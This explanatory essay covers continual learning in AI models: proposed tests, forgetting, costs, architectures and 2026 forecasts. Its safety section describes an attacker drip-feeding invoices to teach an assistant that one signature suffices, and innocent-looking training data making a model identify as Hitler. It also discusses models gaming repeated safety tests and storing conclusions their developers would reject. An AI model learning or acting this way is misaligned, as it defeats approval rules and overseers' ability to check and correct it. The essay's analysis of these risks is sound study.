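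## What a breakthrough in learning on the fly would require

Learning more from each invoice would be only part of a breakthrough. An assistant would also have to keep its beliefs consistent, cope with vague feedback, and go on learning for years at a price somebody will pay. Researchers haven't agreed on milestones for this, and *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* lists the choice of milestones as an open question. An employer could start with these tests:

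| Requirement | Test | The system passes if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learn from a few experiences | Give it and some new employees the same twenty examples of an unfamiliar task | It does as well on new cases as a typical employee |
| Revise one belief | Raise the signature limit from €10,000 to €15,000 | Every answer that depends on the limit changes, and no other answer does |
| Learn from delayed, ambiguous feedback | Have it make one-off decisions for months, with results arriving weeks later | It ends up deciding better than a copy that received the same results in shuffled order |
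| Choose what is worth learning | Give it a month of unsorted messages and files | It does as well as a copy whose lessons an expert picked |
| Keep learning | Update it 2,000 times | It still knows its early lessons and learns new ones as fast as at the start |
| Stay affordable | Compare it with the same model using ordinary notes | The improvement is worth more than the extra cost |

None of these six tests requires the weights to change. If a system passed them all by saving what it learned in text files, the debate over whether learning requires changing the weights would lose most of its practical importance.

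### How close current systems come

Models do best at learning from a few experiences, as long as those experiences stay in context. GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games faster than most people, but those games have fixed rules, unlike a podcast's audience.

Changing the weights takes far more experience, especially with reinforcement learning. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that pre-training gives a model something to learn from at every token, while in reinforcement learning it may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives feedback on whether it succeeded. A right-or-wrong result carries at most one bit, so an attempt of 10,000 tokens yields at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token.

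Notes have a clear advantage for revising a belief, because one edit changes what every later session reads. The assistant could still fail if other notes depend on the old limit, such as a list of suppliers whose bills always need two signatures. In *Continual Learning Bench*, agents often kept outdated beliefs even after feedback that those beliefs were wrong. Weight updates are further from passing. After O'Neill and colleagues taught their small model twenty facts in a row, it failed most questions about the earlier facts and got worse at general questions.

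In *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026), the AI researcher Stephanie Chan suggests that the brain may offer a better approach. Chan borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of a "web of beliefs", in which logic and basic values sit at the centre, where people hold them tightly, and everyday beliefs sit at the edge, where experience can easily change them. Chan also cites evidence that the neocortex, which normally learns slowly, can learn fast when new information fits what it already knows. Neural networks may partly share this structure, but nobody has shown how to make sure the right beliefs end up at the centre.

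Delayed, ambiguous feedback is even harder to learn from, and no method clearly did so in the July 2026 test on share prices. Part of the difficulty is statistical and would affect any learner. Suppose one way of opening a video keeps most viewers watching in 60% of videos and another does in 50%. An editor who saw only the results would need nearly 400 videos of each kind to have a good chance of telling which opening works better. Human editors manage with far fewer because they also read the comments, ask people what bored them, and think about why a video failed. Reasoning should therefore be especially useful with this kind of feedback.

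Self-distillation could then store the conclusion in the weights. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* points out that this method needs no automatic check of the result, only a model that learned the right thing during the session. But if the model drew the wrong conclusion from an ambiguous result, the training would make the mistake permanent.

Choosing what to learn is also largely unsolved. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer in January that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out for itself what problem it was solving. He said existing methods still depend on people to prepare their data. Dan Biderman, a co-founder of Engram, says nobody knows what belongs in a model's weights. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, he says the number of a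 hotel room from a year ago is best written down, while the password to one's home is worth memorising.

His co-founder Jessy Lin argues that some things have to be in the weights because nobody would think to look them up. An employee who hears about a colleague's project may remember a related one and mention it unasked, whereas a search needs a query. This is a good objection to simple retrieval but a weaker one against a model that starts each session by reading a short index of everything the team is doing. Such an index would have to leave a lot out, though.

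A model that keeps learning must forget very little with each update, because small losses compound. If an old lesson has a 99.9% chance of surviving each update, only about 14% of the earliest lessons remain after 2,000 updates. At 99.99%, about 82% remain. Experiments with language models have mostly covered much shorter sequences of updates and found much larger losses.

A single edit to a model's weights can have a large effect. The Rio Times reports that in an experiment MIT researchers published on 2 November, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Learning on the fly would also require such gains to accumulate. The 27-billion-weight model that edited itself later that month started every session from its original weights, so its gains never added up, and it withdrew its edit in five of eight reported sessions. Cursor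 comes closer to continuous updating. A five-hour cycle would produce about 1,750 updates a year if it never paused, but all users share the result, and engineers still have to supervise the process.

Context may also reduce forgetting. Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* describes tests of the idea that a model can use its context to identify its task, so that training changes only what is relevant to that task.

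Learning in the weights might do well on cost. Biderman, a founder describing his own product, says that a model trained on a team's material can use 100 tokens to answer a question that would take the best frontier models 100,000. The saving in money is smaller than it sounds, because at the $0.20 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for rereading stored context, 100,000 tokens cost two cents. A training run that cost $100 would pay for itself after about 5,000 questions, or sooner if the frontier model also had to search and write a lot. A large team might ask that many questions in a week, but one person could take years.

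### Two kinds of learning and a controller

Most of these methods add learning to a finished language model. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose a system that would learn for itself from the beginning. They argue that engineers currently do much of a model's learning for it by selecting the data, ordering the training stages and checking the results. Their three-part system would do these jobs itself.

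System A learns from observation. It predicts one part of what it perceives from another and adjusts itself to reduce the error, as a language model does in pre-training. Babies learn the sounds of their native language this way. System A can find abstract patterns in huge amounts of data, but it can't select what to observe next, and it has trouble telling causes from coincidences.

System B learns from action. It tries things and adjusts its policy π, the rule by which it acts, to maximise the total reward it expects:

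J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here r is the reward for taking action a in situation s at time t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward that arrives 500 steps later counts for less than 1% of an immediate one, which helps explain why late feedback contributes so little to learning. Children learn to walk largely through System B, which can discover solutions nobody has demonstrated but usually needs a great many attempts.

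The two systems can help each other. System B can use System A's predictions to simulate actions before taking them, and System A's errors to find where there is something to learn. System B can also get better data for System A by turning its head, opening a file or asking a question.

System M controls when System A and System B run and learn. It monitors a few signals, such as uncertainty and prediction error, rather than the raw data, and uses them to connect or disconnect System A, System B and a memory of past events. If the company's controller reversed a payment, for example, System M might detect that System A had failed to predict this, save the event, and have System B ask the finance manager about it. At night, System M could shut out new input and replay the week's reversals, much as the brain replays memories during sleep.

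System M's rules stay fixed for the system's whole life. To find good rules, Dupoux and colleagues would imitate evolution. In an inner loop, a system learns over one simulated life. An outer loop scores that life, then adjusts System M's rules and the starting state of Systems A and B for the next one. Each life gives the outer loop only one data point, so they expect to need millions of lives with millions of data points each, or trillions in all. The simulated worlds would also have to be varied and realistic, and run much faster than real time.

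Dupoux and colleagues report no experiments with their proposed design. It most directly addresses how a system chooses what to learn. It does less to prevent forgetting, since learning can damage old knowledge even when the controller picks the right moment for it. To test a complete system, they would compare it with people on how many tries it needs to learn a new video game, or how many hours of speech it needs to learn a language. GPT-6 Astra has arguably passed a small version of the game test without any such controller.

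Their paper also separates ways of learning from ways of thinking. A system can learn from observation or from action, and in either case it can react quickly or reason slowly. It could therefore use a chain of thought to improve both kinds of learning, for instance by working out what caused an event, but it would still need a way to store the result.

### One shared model or millions of different ones

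A method could pass all six tests and still be hard to offer to millions of customers. Providers save money by batching requests, so that a chip loads the weights once and uses them for many users together. This no longer works if every user has different weights. Storing a thousand copies of a model the size of Llama 3 70B would also take 140 terabytes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that this is a serious problem for Google's Hope, which can change almost all of its weights in a session. It is less serious for Titans, an earlier Google design that updates only a small memory network. The essay therefore predicts that companies will adopt such models before individuals do, since a company that pays a senior engineer $200,000 could afford a custom model that knows its business.

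Small adapters are a cheaper option. Transformer compares the memory one adapter needs to the size of a short iPhone video, and Engram trains adapters for whole teams. But Engram's method needs access to a model's weights, so it is easiest to use with open models. An adapter also works only with the model it was trained for. Datawizz (2026), which sells software for retraining specialised models, keeps versioned records of user feedback so that customers can use them to train the next model.

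If copies of a model didn't share what they learned, AI would lose one of its main advantages over human workers. Patel imagines that in late 2027, a user will work with an AI for a week and then give it a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, the shared model absorbs what that copy learned, and everybody benefits. Sharing makes sense for a lesson such as how to fix a common software bug, but not for one company's signature limit. Patel also expects diminishing returns. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he suggests that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot from their work, but the millionth might see very little that the others had missed.

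Merging lessons can also expose private information. A shared model that had trained on one company's contracts might reveal their terms to a competitor. Datawizz's software can redact sensitive data before training, but removing a name is much easier than removing a business strategy. Biderman hopes that workers will one day be able to take their AI's learned skills to their next job without taking their employer's secrets. That would require separating skills from secrets that the AI learned from the same experience.

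An attacker could also teach the model something harmful. When a customer uploads a dataset for fine-tuning, the developer can screen all of it at once. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay from June 2026, warns that an attacker could feed material to a learning assistant one piece at a time, which is much harder to detect. For example, a dishonest supplier might write "one signature is enough, as agreed" on fifty small invoices to teach the assistant to accept a single signature, then send a large one.

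Harmful training data can look harmless even to someone who reads all of it. In mid-2026 the AI safety researcher Owain Evans discussed an example with Zershaaneh Qureshi, a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Evans's team trained a model on innocent facts about a person, such as a favourite soup or composer. The model inferred that the person was Adolf Hitler and began to identify as him, although the training data would have passed a thorough safety audit.

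### Safety tests for a model that keeps changing

Developers publish the results of their safety tests in a model card, which Chan compares to a nutrition label. Each card covers one fixed version of a model. Chan imagines each of the 500 largest American companies updating its own model every minute, which would produce more than 260 million versions a year. Safety testing and the reinforcement learning that makes models helpful and harmless are both too expensive to repeat for every version.

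Ordinary updates can undo safety training. Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that this training is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so a model that forgets old skills can also forget to refuse dangerous requests. Chan gives two examples from fine-tuning. Researchers found that training on common, harmless datasets can make a model less safe. The researcher Jack Morris turned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B back into something like a raw text predictor by training it on a small collection of web pages.

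Developers may be able to limit this damage. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that the training examples that change a model's weights most also do the most harm to its safety training. When the researchers filtered these examples out, models kept much more of their safety training and still performed competitively on the tasks they were learning. But an example may change the weights a lot because it contradicts what the model learned earlier, as news of a changed rule would. An assistant with such a filter might be safer but slower to correct outdated knowledge.

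A model's work can also change it for the worse. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to employees who become less honest about their time because their firm rewards billable hours. The essay adds that a model might think about a conflict between its goals, settle it in a way its developer wouldn't like, and save the conclusion. Any copies that share its memory would inherit that conclusion. Notes in plain text are easier to inspect and remove than changes to weights, but they are easier for a misbehaving model to copy elsewhere. Dupoux and colleagues note that an animal's internal rewards can lead it into addiction, and that an AI that learns from signals such as curiosity might go wrong in a similar way.

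Repeating the same tests brings a further problem, since the model may learn to pass them without becoming any safer. Chan suggests relying more on checks that run while the model is in use, such as classifiers that screen its output or cheap probes that read its internal activity. Another option is to test for consistency when the right answer itself may have changed. If f is a change to a question x that shouldn't matter, a model M should satisfy

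M(f(x)) = M(x)

For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws change between 2025 and 2030. But a model that is consistently wrong would also pass a consistency check. Chan says that researchers haven't yet applied these methods to continually learning models and that the methods probably won't be enough.

In February 2026 Amodei suggested a simpler solution to Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist. He doubted that continual learning was necessary, and said that going without it might be one way to make AI safe. He said alignment is currently easier because every copy of a model has the same fixed weights. He was sceptical about international treaties on AI, but thought an agreement to avoid one particular path "at least doesn't seem dead on arrival".

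If Amodei is right that long contexts are nearly enough, such an agreement would sacrifice little. But if it banned only updating weights after release, models could still change their behaviour through notes and shared memories. Banning those too would outlaw features that millions of people already use. Anthropic, Amodei's company, was also working on continual learning at the time and would have had to give up that research.

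### Forecasts and what happened by December 2026

Some of the disagreement about when continual learning will arrive comes from people forecasting different things.

| Who and when | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 of AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | Not yet due |
| Patel, December 2025 | Laboratories release something they call continual learning in 2026, and human-level learning takes another 5 to 10 years | Early forms exist, and the rest is not yet due |
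| Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, December 2025 | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Not met by the six tests |
| *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, January 2026 | Methods like Titans and Hope reach frontier models in the not too distant future | No public sign of it |
| *Prosaic Continual Learning*, early 2026 | Learning through notes becomes quite useful during 2026 and 2027 | Largely borne out |
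| Amodei, February 2026 | A good chance of solving continual learning within one or two years | Due between February 2027 and February 2028 |
| Dupoux and colleagues, March 2026 | Fully autonomous learners with broad abilities are probably decades away | Not yet due |

Amodei also made a more testable forecast on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel asked when he would have no preference between a human video editor and an AI if each had worked with him for six months. Amodei's hunch, at about 50/50, was one to three years, and he was at least 95% confident that it would happen within ten. Patel still preferred people in November 2026, but this doesn't contradict the forecast because less than a year had passed.

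By December, companies had released several products that learn in some sense. Codex could keep notes and search its earlier context windows, Cursor was retraining Composer on its users' reactions, and Datawizz was selling a feature called Continuous Learning. None of these products gives each user a frontier model whose weights change as it learns from that user's work. Douglas may have meant a weaker standard, and models did get much better at using notes and practice during 2026. But few employers would call the result satisfying if they had to correct their assistant's work as often in its sixth month as in its first.

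According to the overhang argument, models could suddenly improve at many things if a method connected the vast knowledge already in their weights with their ability to learn quickly in context. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, after which the length of tasks that AI could complete began to grow faster. But the largest published experiment with Titans used 760 million weights, and the largest with the full Hope design used 1.3 billion, although Google also added some parts of Hope to a model with 8 billion. A year after Hope's release, it was still unclear whether these methods would work in a frontier model.

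Patel expects progress to be gradual. He compares continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers were still improving years later. Companies are quick to release whatever they have, so he thinks that the public will see a broken early version long before a complete one, and that competitors will soon copy it. The history of notes and memory features fits this view so far.

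AI could speed up the research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI. If research on learning sped up by the same factor, Patel's estimate of five to ten years would shrink to about three to five. But the 1.9 figure comes from benchmark scores, and in 2026 the models with the best scores didn't always gain the most from experience.

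Gradual research can produce a sudden change in usefulness. Suppose researchers cut the chance that a model loses an old lesson from 1% per update to 0.1%, and later to 0.01%. After 2,000 updates, the first improvement raises the share of early lessons that survive from almost nothing to 14%, which is still far too low for the model to be useful as an employee. The second improvement is also tenfold, but it raises the share to 82%. An employer who tried all three versions would probably remember only the last as a breakthrough.
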